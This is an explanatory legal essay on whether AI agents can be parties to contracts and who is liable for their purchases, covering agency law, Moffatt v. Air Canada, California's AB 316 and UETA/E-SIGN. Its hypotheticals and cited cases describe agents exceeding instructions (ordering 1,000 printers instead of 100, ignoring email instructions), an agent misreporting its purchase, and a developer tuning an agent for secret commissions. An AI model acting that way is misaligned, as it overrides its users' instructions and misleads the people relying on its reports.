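# Can an AI Agent Be a Party to a Contract, and Who Answers for Its Contracts?

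## What it takes to be a party to a contract

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and its parties are the persons who gain rights and take on duties under it. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders, without a person approving each one. Mastercard has announced agents that can buy services for a business, such as advertising for a coffee shop's launch, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, which lets its agents pay merchants for a user, but the user must still approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects users to come to approve general instructions instead of individual purchases, so that no human decides anything at the moment of payment.

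Under American and English law, when software makes a contract, the party bound by it is the person behind the software or a company that the software runs, not the software itself. This rule is easy to apply when the agent does what its user wanted.

Suppose a firm tells its AI agent to buy 100 printers at up to $200 each, and the agent orders 1,000 at $200. The firm meant to spend at most $20,000 and now faces a bill for $200,000. Nobody at the firm, the seller or the company that built the agent chose the number 1,000, but all three have a stake in what happens next. The firm is the agent's deployer, meaning the person or company that uses an agent for its own ends. The seller is the counterparty, the other side of the contract, and the company that built the agent is the developer.

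### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

Most contracts form when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. The textbook chapter *The Agreement*, following the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, defines an offer as a show of willingness to make a bargain that justifies the other person in thinking that their agreement will conclude it. In the printer example, the agent's order would normally be the offer and the seller's confirmation the acceptance.

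Courts decide whether two sides agreed by asking what a reasonable person would have taken their words and conduct to mean, not what each side privately meant. Lawyers call this the objective test, and American law students usually learn it from a case about a farm in Virginia. In December 1952, A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant check that he and his wife would sell W. O. Lucy their farm of about 470 acres for $50,000, and both Zehmers signed. The men had been drinking, and Zehmer later said he was bluffing to make Lucy admit he did not have the money. He had whispered to his wife that it was a joke.

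In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia made the Zehmers sell to Lucy. The judges doubted that Zehmer had been joking, but held that the contract would bind him even if he had been, because Lucy took the sale seriously and had good reason to. The two men had discussed the deal for some forty minutes and redrafted the note so that Mrs. Zehmer could sign it too, and Lucy hired a lawyer to check the title within days. The court wrote that the "mental assent of the parties is not requisite". It allowed one exception, which applies when a person gives their own words an unusual meaning and the other side knows it. A seller who knew that the firm wanted only 100 printers could not rely on the apparent meaning of an order for 1,000. That exception is much harder to apply when the seller is also using a program and no human on either side reads the order.

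English law uses the same test, and the parties' conduct can matter more than the paperwork. In *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG* (2010), RTS supplied production lines to Müller at an agreed price of £1,682,000. Their draft contract would take effect only once both had signed it, but neither did. The UK Supreme Court still found a binding contract, because the parties had settled essentially all the terms, carried out substantial work and then changed the delivery plan as though a contract existed. So if a firm finds 1,000 printers in its warehouse and starts using them, a court may treat that as agreement.

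Under the objective test, a program's lack of a mind does not by itself prevent it from agreeing to a contract, because contract law has never required courts to look inside anyone's mind. *The Phantom Agent*, an article on AI and legal intent, makes the broader point that courts in many areas of law routinely infer or impute intent because they need it to allocate blame and manage risk. But Zehmer wrote the note himself, while no one at the firm wrote the order for 1,000 printers. A court can use the objective test to interpret that order, but the test does not settle whose order it was.

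### Legal persons and companies

A party to a contract has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold rights, owe duties, own property, sue and be sued. In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of such rights and obligations. The bundle can differ between kinds of legal person, and legal systems have granted versions of it to companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

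Treating the printer agent as the buyer in its own right shows why a contract needs this bundle. The seller has to transfer ownership of the printers to someone, and software cannot own them. Someone also has to owe the $200,000. If the money does not arrive, the seller needs someone to sue and, after winning, property to collect from. A program may hold the password to a bank account, but the money in the account belongs to whoever the law recognises as its owner.

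Companies show that a party to a contract need not be human, but also how much human help a nonhuman party has needed. A company can act only through others; as the business-law textbook *Agency and Employment* puts it, "we can't shake hands with General Motors". When a purchasing manager signs for General Motors, the company is the party to the contract, not the manager. Even a company's state of mind usually has to come from a human. The Law Commission notes that an English court can generally convict a company only if the court can attribute to it what a particular human did and thought.

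A company's owners are not parties to its contracts either. In *Domino's Pizza, Inc. v. McDonald* (2006), McDonald held shares in a company called JWM and acted for it in its dealings with Domino's. The US Supreme Court held that someone in that position has no rights or liability under the company's contracts, so McDonald could not base a discrimination claim on JWM's contract.

The second half of that rule is the liability shield, which means that a company's owners do not personally owe its debts. Suppose the firm that wanted printers is a company with $30,000 in the bank and nothing else. It still owes the seller the full $200,000, because the shield does not protect the company itself. But the seller can take only the $30,000 and whatever it can recover of the printers, not the owners' houses or savings. The Law Commission reports that limited liability has been described as a "privilege",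 and English law requires a company to register with the state, disclose its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file accounts every year in return.

### Acting for someone else

The law of agency lets a manager bind General Motors. A legal agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and authority is the legal agent's power to bind the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of authority. A legal agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to take the action. It has apparent authority when the other side reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives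 the example of a whiskey bar's manager who curates the menu and decides to order mocktail supplies for January. The bar may never have mentioned mocktails, but buying them is plausibly part of the manager's job.

An AI agent does not hold the manager's legal position just because both are called agents. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the agent consents to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting that Restatement as its sole Reporter, argues in a 2026 article that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the legal agent of neither. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, agrees and adds that a legal agent needs assets of its own because it is liable for losses it causes to its principal or to outsiders.

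If a human purchasing clerk had placed the printer order, buying 1,000 instead of 100, the firm might well have to pay, because the seller could rely on the clerk's apparent authority. But the clerk would have broken a duty to the firm to stay within their actual authority, and the firm could claim its loss from them. Few clerks could pay $180,000, but they do have wages and a job to lose. The AI agent has neither, and the firm could not claim against it. The firm could then look only to the company that supplied the agent. Stern and Greenwood think that such a company could in some circumstances be the customer's legal agent, with all the duties that follow, even though its software cannot be.

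Instead of agency, the law needs attribution, which treats what a machine did as the act of a particular person. Mik thinks this is straightforward. If the AI agent is a tool, the person who uses it answers for it, and no one has to ask whether it had authority. This simple rule probably gives the right answer for most purchases. It is less obviously right when the AI agent orders ten times as much as the user asked for, and in such cases agency law's rules about authority become appealing again.

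### Validity, attribution and personhood

People discussing AI and contracts often confuse three questions that have different answers: whether a contract made by software is valid, whom it binds, and whether the software itself could be bound.

A contract made through an AI agent is generally valid. The E-SIGN Act, a US federal law from 2000, bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" took part in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An electronic agent is a program that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time. The firm therefore cannot escape the printer order merely by pointing out that no human placed it.

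The condition at the end of that rule raises the second question. In a 2026 overview of American law, the law firm Baker McKenzie reads the Act as giving courts discretion to decide when attribution is appropriate. Courts would consider practical factors, such as which permissions and credentials the buying firm gave its agent and how it presented the agent to sellers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI, likewise holds that attribution depends on evidence of the arrangement under which the system acted. A court could accept that software can form a contract and still find that this order was not the buying firm's.

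Under present law, the printer agent could not itself owe the $200,000, because it has no legal personality. Better software would not change this, since, as Mik points out, legal capacity comes from a legislator's decision and not from technical complexity. AI agents can make valid contracts because the law attributes those contracts to someone else. People who overlook this often conclude either that AI agents can be parties, because their contracts are valid, or that nobody is bound, because AI agents cannot be parties. There may still be cases where nobody is liable for what an AI system did. The Law Commission calls these "liability gaps" and thinks they are more likely with highly autonomous systems. It adds that the law already leaves some harms without anyone to pay for them, and that the real issue is whether a particular gap is acceptable.

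### Four questions for every case

Courts, legislatures and company founders have tried quite different ways of dealing with contracts made by software. Four questions make it possible to compare them:

1. Whom does the contract bind?
2. Whose assets pay?
3. Who can see what the agent is doing, and stop it?
4. What incentive does the developer have?

Because of the liability shield, a contract can clearly bind a company and still leave the seller of 1,000 printers with only $30,000, so who is bound and how much the seller recovers are separate questions. The bound party may also try to pass its loss on to someone else. Wagman describes an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget and books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. The loss might fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the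 provider whose model misread it, or one of several businesses in between, and Wagman finds no settled rule for choosing among them. The printer firm has a somewhat better argument than this family, because an instruction to buy 100 printers cannot be read as an instruction to buy 1,000.

Someone needs to be able to monitor and stop the agent because a money judgment comes late. If the agent orders another 1,000 printers every morning, the seller and the firm both want someone who can switch it off. *Governing agentic AI* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, which argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons have worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act in the world without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human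 holds the responsible role. Rajagopalan tests five doctrines of liability, including agency and negligence, and finds that all fail when there is no identifiable developer or deployer. Making the software a legal person would not help much on its own, because it would not supply a representative, assets or a way to stop the activity. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls an agent in this position an "orphan", for instance one whose deployer has died or dissolved.

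The developer's incentive is the least visible of the four in court, where the dispute is usually between a buyer and a seller. But a rule about who pays also affects who has reason to take care. Wagman cites the card industry, which shifted certain counterfeit-fraud losses onto whichever party had not adopted chip technology, giving that party a strong reason to upgrade. For AI, the Law Commission says that separating developers from liability might encourage innovation, but might also turn AI systems into "liability shields" that protect developers from reasonable accountability.

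The developer could have built in a check that compares each printer order with the user's instruction before sending it. It has a financial reason to do so only if it might have to pay some of the $180,000 for the unwanted printers. The firm could have capped the agent's card at $20,000, which might have been even cheaper than adding the check.

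## Moffatt v. Air Canada and the law of agency

Moffatt v. Air Canada, a 2024 Canadian case, tested whether a business can deny responsibility for what its software tells a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight there from Vancouver. The site's support chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that a passenger who had already travelled could claim one by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the policy did not cover requests made after the trip, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page of the same website that said so.

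Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The two sides never settled.

Moffatt then went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chat.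 He added that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline's argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had been chatting with an employee, since a business is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers as part of their job.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Damages made up $650.88 of this, the difference between the $1,630.36 that Rivers thought Moffatt had paid and the $979.48 that the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. The rest was interest and tribunal fees. (The two ticket prices in the ruling actually add up to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to an arithmetic slip.)

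The ruling is about negligence, not contract. Moffatt had not named a legal theory, so Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers did not decide whether the chatbot's promise of a refund became part of the contract to fly. Air Canada raised a contractual defence based on its standard terms, but the defence failed because the airline had not given the tribunal a copy.

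The distinction made little financial difference here, because Moffatt ended up paying about what the chatbot had promised, but it could matter a lot in other cases. An airline that had tested its chatbot carefully might defeat a negligence claim, but a party to a contract generally owes what it promised, however careful it was. So the printer seller can use *Moffatt* only by analogy. The ruling suggests that the buying firm cannot disown an order for 1,000 printers merely by blaming the software that sent it, but it does not suggest that the order made a contract. The ruling also does not address developers or mention who built the chatbot, and Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the chatbot's nature.

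### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since barred the argument that Rivers rejected. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, passed as AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused them harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The change is smaller than it sounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), gave *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt at this defence, but the committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the enacted text expressly lets defendants present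 evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

It is unclear whether the ban covers contract claims. The text covers "an action", which the law firm Baker Botts reads as any civil action. But the section refers to harm and comparative fault, which are negligence terms, and the committee's analysis discusses negligence throughout. A seller suing a firm for the price of 1,000 printers would have to show only that the firm agreed to buy them, not that AI harmed the seller. The firm would probably reply that it never authorised an order of that size. AB 316 probably still allows that defence, because the firm would be denying that there was an agreement, not claiming that the AI acted on its own.

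The ban would matter more if the firm sued the agent's developer over the $180,000 it spent on unwanted printers. The developer could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that the firm should have set a spending limit on the agent's card.

### Software in the Restatement

A comment on section 1.04, the definitions section of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). Programs cannot be principals or legal agents because they have no legal personality.

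DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, an article from about the time the Restatement came out, compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Only a person can be a legal agent, and intelligence has little to do with it. A minor can be an agent, and can even bind an adult principal to a contract that the minor could not make alone, but a far more capable AI system cannot because it is not a person.

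An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee on a "frolic", meaning that the employee was pursuing their own purposes and not the employer's. DeMott explains that the user of a program that malfunctions has no such excuse, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated the malfunction. On this view, the order for 1,000 printers is the firm's own order, as if someone at the firm had typed 100 and the zero key had stuck. The objective test applies as usual, and the firm's best argument is that the seller knew, or should have known, that the number was a mistake.

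An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, takes the opposite view, arguing that a sufficiently sophisticated program is neither a thing nor a tool, and that treating it as its user's legal agent would protect both the user and everyone who deals with it. This view is attractive because agency law already has rules for helpers who misread their instructions, and because such a program, unlike a typewriter, can decide which supplier to use. But only some of those rules work for software.

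### Authority and ratification

Actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, because no principal can spell everything out. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although other services cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to spend that much, because the job was urgent and the boss had said nothing about price.

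The printer agent fails this test, since nobody told to buy 100 printers could reasonably believe that the firm wanted 1,000. The case would be closer if the firm had told it to "equip the new office". A court would then have to decide what the software reasonably believed, which is an odd question because the Restatement classes software with typewriters. The court could instead ask what a sensible clerk would have understood from the same words. That seems workable, but it shifts the inquiry from the agent's belief to the firm's instruction.

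Apparent authority fits software better, because it depends on what the principal did and what the other side reasonably concluded. DeMott illustrates its limits with *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a 2006 case. Albert Arillotta emailed CSX offering to buy old railcars for scrap, and later paid $115,757.36 with a cheque that bounced. He did not work for Recovery Express, but it had given him an email address with its name in it, so CSX sued the company. The court held that an email address alone did not show authority to buy railcars, because otherwise a night watchman with a company address could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

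An older case went the other way. Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for recitals to show how faithful its recordings were, and told its booking agent to promise them payment only out of each recital's revenue. The agent instead promised unconditional payment, which was standard in the music business. The court sided with the singer who sued, because nothing about the recitals should have made a singer suspect such an unusual limit.

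The printer seller's position depends on which of these cases is closest to its own. If the firm registered the agent on the seller's ordering system and had paid for the agent's earlier orders, the seller could reasonably trust the next one, though perhaps not one ten times the usual size. If an unknown program entered the firm's name in a web form, the seller would be relying on the program's own statement, which is not enough under agency law.

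Treating the agent as a tool gives a different result here. If the program using the web form really was the firm's, the firm itself placed the order, and the contract binds it unless the seller had reason to suspect a mistake. The tool rule therefore favours sellers, while agency law would let the firm escape the contract when a seller had been too trusting.

Ratification means approving an unauthorised act afterwards, so that it binds the principal as if it had been authorised from the start. It works for software with little change, because it depends on what people do once they learn of the act. Stern and Greenwood expect courts to consider whether a customer ratified a purchase that exceeded the agent's authority. A firm that learned of the order and began installing all 1,000 printers would probably have ratified it. If the agent had reported buying only 100, the firm would have a good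 argument that it had not ratified the order, since a principal must generally know the important facts before it can ratify. The firm also could not ratify just the 100 printers it wanted, because ratification covers the whole transaction. It would have to negotiate a smaller order with the seller.

Some businesses honour their software's mistakes. Desai and Riedl cite a company whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. Its chief executive charged the customers those prices and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

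Scholz (2018) argues that courts should treat algorithms as "constructive agents", which would make a company answerable for contracts it had authorised or later ratified. Scholz criticises American statutes on electronic agents, worrying that treating every contract made by an algorithm as properly formed because it is electronic would invite fraud and market manipulation.

The rest of agency law governs the legal agent's own duties, which fit software badly because it can neither give the consent that agency requires nor owe loyalty. A human agent who breaks these duties may become liable on the deal itself, lose their pay or owe punitive damages. Desai and Riedl point out that these penalties deter people because people fear them, and a program does not. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for describing problems with AI agents, such as users knowing too little about what the agent is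 doing, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on them.

Sellers also lose a second person to sue when an AI agent, rather than a human one, buys without revealing whom it is buying for. Under agency law, a human agent who does this generally becomes a party to the contract alongside the principal.

### Who is the principal?

The firm is clearly the principal in the printer example, but other cases are less clear. Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot, but the chatbot was there to speak for the airline. A shopping agent may follow a user's request, a retailer's settings and a developer's training at once. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on American agency law, argues that AI agents do not fit the two-party structure the law assumes, because model trainers, hosting companies, application developers and users jointly shape what an agent does.

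Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* describes developers as "shadow principals", who exert a persistent but obscured influence over an agent while it supposedly acts for the user. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee argues that such developers fall outside the existing categories of agency law, which leaves courts without a clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. Stocker and Lehr (2025) make a similar point about "double agents" that serve platforms or advertisers as well as users. If a printer company paid a firm's human clerk a secret commission on large orders, the clerk would be disloyal and the firm could sue. If the developer of the firm's AI agent took the same commission and tuned the agent to place large orders, the firm would first have to show that the developer owed it any loyalty.

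Stern and Greenwood's theory that the supplier can be its customer's legal agent would help the firm here. Wu similarly reasons that only the provider, not its code, can hold authority and exceed it. Courts have had little chance to test the idea. As of June 2026, Baker McKenzie counted few American laws or rulings that mention AI agents.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March, but the Ninth Circuit, an appeal court, lifted the order in August 2026. The Act punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access to a computer. According to Ravia and Hammer (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent*, the appeal court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person",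 so the user is the one accessing Amazon.

That applies the Restatement's view of software to a modern AI agent, though the dispute was about computer access, not a contract. The decision also depended on how the assistant worked. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but the servers do not communicate with Amazon directly. The court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access. Wu objects that this gives too much weight to where the software runs, since many agents now run on their developers' own machines. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for, and presume that it was the user unless the developer had used the session for its own ends. The same test would also suit the printer agent with the hidden commission.

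### Agreements or engineering

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, thinks agency law is the wrong place to start. *Algorithms, Agreements, and Agency* (2020) argues that most of agency law "translates very poorly" to algorithms, which lack intent, reasonable understanding and legal personality. *Autonomous Organizations* adds that it can be unclear who the principal is, and that agency law's liability rules are complex. Bayern would instead let people give a program's output legal effect by agreement. The same idea underlies Bayern's proposal for companies run by software.

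Suppose the firm and its usual supplier sign a contract that makes any order from the firm's program valid, up to 150 printers a month. The program then works like a meter whose reading sets a bill. Nobody has to ask what the program believed or whether it was loyal, and the order for 1,000 printers falls outside the contract.

This works well between businesses that deal with each other regularly, but less well when an agent buys from a shop the user has never heard of. The shop's standard terms will usually provide an agreement there too, but perhaps only the agent has been through the checkout page. The law firm FBT Gibbons thinks these users have a stronger argument than ordinary online shoppers that the process was unfair, because they had no realistic chance to read the terms. It still expects courts to be reluctant to reject standard terms wholesale.

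Desai and Riedl agree with Bayern that courts should not apply agency law directly to software. But they think the concerns behind agency law are the right ones, and they treat them as problems for engineers to solve. Much of their answer relies on application programming interfaces, or APIs, which are fixed formats that one program can use to make requests of another. An agent that buys through a shop's API has to supply a product number, an address and valid payment details, and the shop's system then checks with the bank.

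In the test case, a historian named Marla asks an agent to buy anything about an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book priced at $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. It tries to buy the book, but the card company declines the payment. For smaller purchases, Marla could have set an alert for anything above $250 or disputed the charge afterwards.

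These checks are useful, but a declined card protects the buyer only from purchases above its credit limit. A firm with $250,000 of credit would still receive all 1,000 unwanted printers. An instruction limit coded into the ordering system would catch the error, if someone remembered to set it. Desai and Riedl also maintain that software can be made to report to its user with "little room to disobey", whereas a human agent has plenty. But their footnotes cite the case of a security researcher at Meta whose AI agent ignored her instructions about archiving email. They accept that technical checks do not ensure loyalty, and propose training AI agents to put the user's interests first and avoid conflicts of interest.

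The engineering answer also assumes that sellers can recognise AI agents and turn them away. Perplexity had declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Desai and Riedl cite the March order against Perplexity as a sign that websites will want to know when an AI agent is visiting, but that order is no longer in force. Amazon can still try to block the assistant by technical means, or close the accounts of customers who use it. Wu notes that nothing in the court record suggests Amazon has closed any such accounts.

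## The American electronic-agent statutes

Around 2000, American lawmakers dealt with contracts made by software, which was then mostly stock-ordering systems and online shops. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999 as a model law that state legislatures can enact. Congress passed the E-SIGN Act a year later, and it is now the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*.

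The main problem the acts had to solve was that many American laws required a written document or a signature, and it was unclear whether an email would satisfy them. UETA's drafters cite a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep cancelled cheques. Under both acts, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because it is electronic.

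The acts do little beyond that. In one of the UETA drafters' examples, a buyer emails an offer to buy 100 widgets for $1,000, and the seller accepts by email. The emails satisfy the rule that certain sales need a signed writing. If they left out the number of widgets, the contract would be unenforceable, just as it would be on paper. The drafters wrote that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute", and they deliberately left attribution and mistake to existing law. The firm whose agent ordered 1,000 printers instead of 100 would be arguing about those two issues. E-SIGN similarly leaves people's rights and obligations unchanged, apart from requirements for paper and ink.

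The states adopted UETA quickly. Gabriel (2000), who sat on the drafting committee, listed 23 that had already done so. According to DLA Piper (2021), New York was the only state without it by the time Illinois joined in 2021. California's version, however, exempts many more kinds of transaction than the model act does. A state that enacts UETA can largely replace E-SIGN's general rules with its own. This concession was useful because a New Jersey report, *UETA Project* (2000), criticized the federal act for intruding on state sovereignty.

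New York has its own statute, which gives electronic records the same force as paper ones but does not mention electronic agents. The law firm Proskauer thinks a New York court might fill the gap with E-SIGN.

### What counts as an electronic agent

UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond", wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". E-SIGN's definition is nearly identical, but specifies that no individual reviews the action at the time it occurs.

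UETA's related term "automated transaction" covers any deal in which, on at least one side, no individual reviews in the ordinary course what happens. A person's purchase of a book is automated if the seller's website takes and confirms the order by itself. The drafters also describe a carmaker whose computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and arranges the shipment because the order falls within limits set in advance.

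The printer agent easily fits these definitions if it places orders on its own. If it fills a basket and waits for a manager to press "buy", it probably does not count as an electronic agent for that purchase, because an individual has reviewed the order. The same product could therefore be an electronic agent or something more like a web browser, depending on its settings.

An electronic agent is never a party under UETA. The act covers transactions between "persons", and its definition of that term lists individuals, companies, government agencies and other legal or commercial entities, but not programs.

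### Contracts that no human has read

Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one. According to the drafters' official comment, the human intention behind such a contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine". For the printer order, it would come from the firm's decision to set up the agent and give it the job.

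Section 14 provides only that a contract "may be formed", and it leaves the terms to other law. It does not identify who is bound. *Anumati* (2026), a technical paper on how AI agents consent to terms of service, cites the section for a broader rule that contracts formed by electronic agents bind the human principal, even without the principal's awareness.

UETA's introduction offers some support for the stronger reading. It states that the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. But the same introduction leaves attribution to law outside the act. The two passages are consistent if the first only prevents the user from relying on the lack of human review as a defence and leaves other defences available.

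### Whose order was it?

Under section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which the other side can prove in any manner. The comment on section 9 treats the acts of a person's electronic agent, which it calls "the tool", as the person's own. In one of its examples, a business has programmed a computer to order goods when its stock figures fall within particular limits. The purchase order is attributable to the business, as it would be if an authorised employee had typed it.

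The drafters explain that this stops a court from ascribing the order to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the operator and the programmer were often the same business. Today a developer programs the printer agent and the buying firm operates it, and the comment gives no way to choose between them. The seller would presumably choose the firm, because its name is on the order.

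The seller could use the firm's login, its past orders or a security code to prove that the order was the firm's. The firm could answer with evidence that a hacker sent it. Even if the order was the firm's, its legal effect under Section 9 depends on the "context and surrounding circumstances", including anything the two sides had agreed.

E-SIGN does not separate these questions. Its electronic-agent rule, section 7001(h), applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but the act provides no test for attribution, so a court would have to turn to the common law. UETA's comments treat the program as a tool, which favours the seller, but they do not decide the case.

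Applied to the printer order, the statutes clear away most of the firm's technical objections:

- The firm showed by its conduct that it was willing to deal electronically, which UETA requires of both sides.
- The electronic order meets any requirement for writing, and the firm's name on it can serve as a signature.
- The lack of human review does not matter.
- The order is probably attributable to the firm, because the firm was operating the agent.

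The seller could still lose, because the computer in the drafters' example orders goods within its limits. The drafters give no example of a computer with a limit of 100 that orders 1,000.

### The drafters' own tenfold mistake

In their comment on section 10, the section on errors, the drafters discuss a buyer who wants 100 widgets but seems to have ordered 1,000. It is a "change" if the buyer sends an order for 100 and the buyer's computer system turns it into 1,000, and an "error" if the buyer types 1,000 by accident. Section 10 covers both, but only when they occur in a transmission between the parties.

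It is hard to say how these statutes apply to the printer agent. The firm gave its software the number 100, the software wrote an order for 1,000, and the seller received that same order. The firm could argue that its agent was a computer system that changed the number, as in the first widget example. The seller could reply that the order did not change in transmission from buyer to seller.

It may not matter who is right, because the firm cannot automatically avoid the order in either case. The first paragraph of section 10 helps only parties that have agreed on a procedure for catching mistakes. Suppose the seller had promised to telephone the firm before accepting any order for more than 150 printers. If the firm did its part under the procedure and the seller shipped 1,000 without calling, the firm could avoid the order. Regular trading partners therefore have good reason to agree on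 such a check.

If the parties have not agreed on a procedure, the ordinary law of mistake governs the dispute. The drafters expressly classify an electronic agent's own mistake as a "system error" and apply the same law to it.

Stern and Greenwood summarise the test in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts for a mistake made by one side. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially hurt the person who made it. That person must not bear the risk of the mistake. Also, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be so unfair as to be unconscionable.

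The firm would have little trouble meeting the first two conditions, since 900 unwanted printers cost $180,000. The condition about risk is harder to meet. Stern and Greenwood ask whether the risk that an AI agent will stray from its instructions is so well known that anyone who uses one accepts it. If courts answer yes, a firm in this position will usually lose, however surprising the order was. That seems harsh when the instruction was as clear as "buy 100 printers", but the firm did choose to let the agent order without approval.

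Whether the seller had reason to know of the mistake will depend on the details. In Stern and Greenwood's example, an agent books a customer a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel has more reason to suspect a mistake if the booking note mentions the conference in Texas. Similarly, a seller that has always shipped this firm 100 printers at a time has reason to suspect an order for 1,000, while a seller dealing with the firm for the first time might see nothing odd about it.

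### When a customer mistypes

Now suppose a woman is shopping online without an AI agent. She wants two $200 printers for her home office but types 22 into the seller's website. The site charges her $4,400 and ships all 22 without asking her to check the order.

Here the second paragraph of section 10 gives her a right to undo the purchase. When she learns of the mistake, she must promptly tell the seller about it and say that she did not mean to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return the printers, following the seller's reasonable instructions, and must not have used them or benefited from them. If she set up the two she wanted and returned the other 20, she might lose the right altogether.

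The drafters thought that people dealing with machines needed this protection because a machine can ship goods before anyone can correct the order. They also wanted to push businesses to build sites that let customers correct errors. If the site had displayed "22 printers, $4,400" and asked the customer to confirm, she would have had that opportunity, and she could rely only on the ordinary law of mistake, not the special right. Section 10 does not let the seller avoid the rule by putting a waiver in its terms.

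The right covers only a mistake that an individual makes while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The firm in the original example does not qualify because it is not an individual and its own agent made the mistake. A consumer whose own AI agent bought 22 printers when she had asked for two would be an individual, but she would not qualify either, because the mistake was her agent's.

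Some commentators read the provision much more generously. Stern and Greenwood tell suppliers of shopping agents that it lets a customer reverse the agent's mistakes if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that individuals may avoid transactions their shopping agents make without an opportunity to prevent or correct errors. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a paper on verifying what an agent is allowed to do, describes the provision more narrowly, as relief for an individual who errs while interacting with an electronic agent. The narrower reading is better, given the wording and the drafters' remark about system errors.

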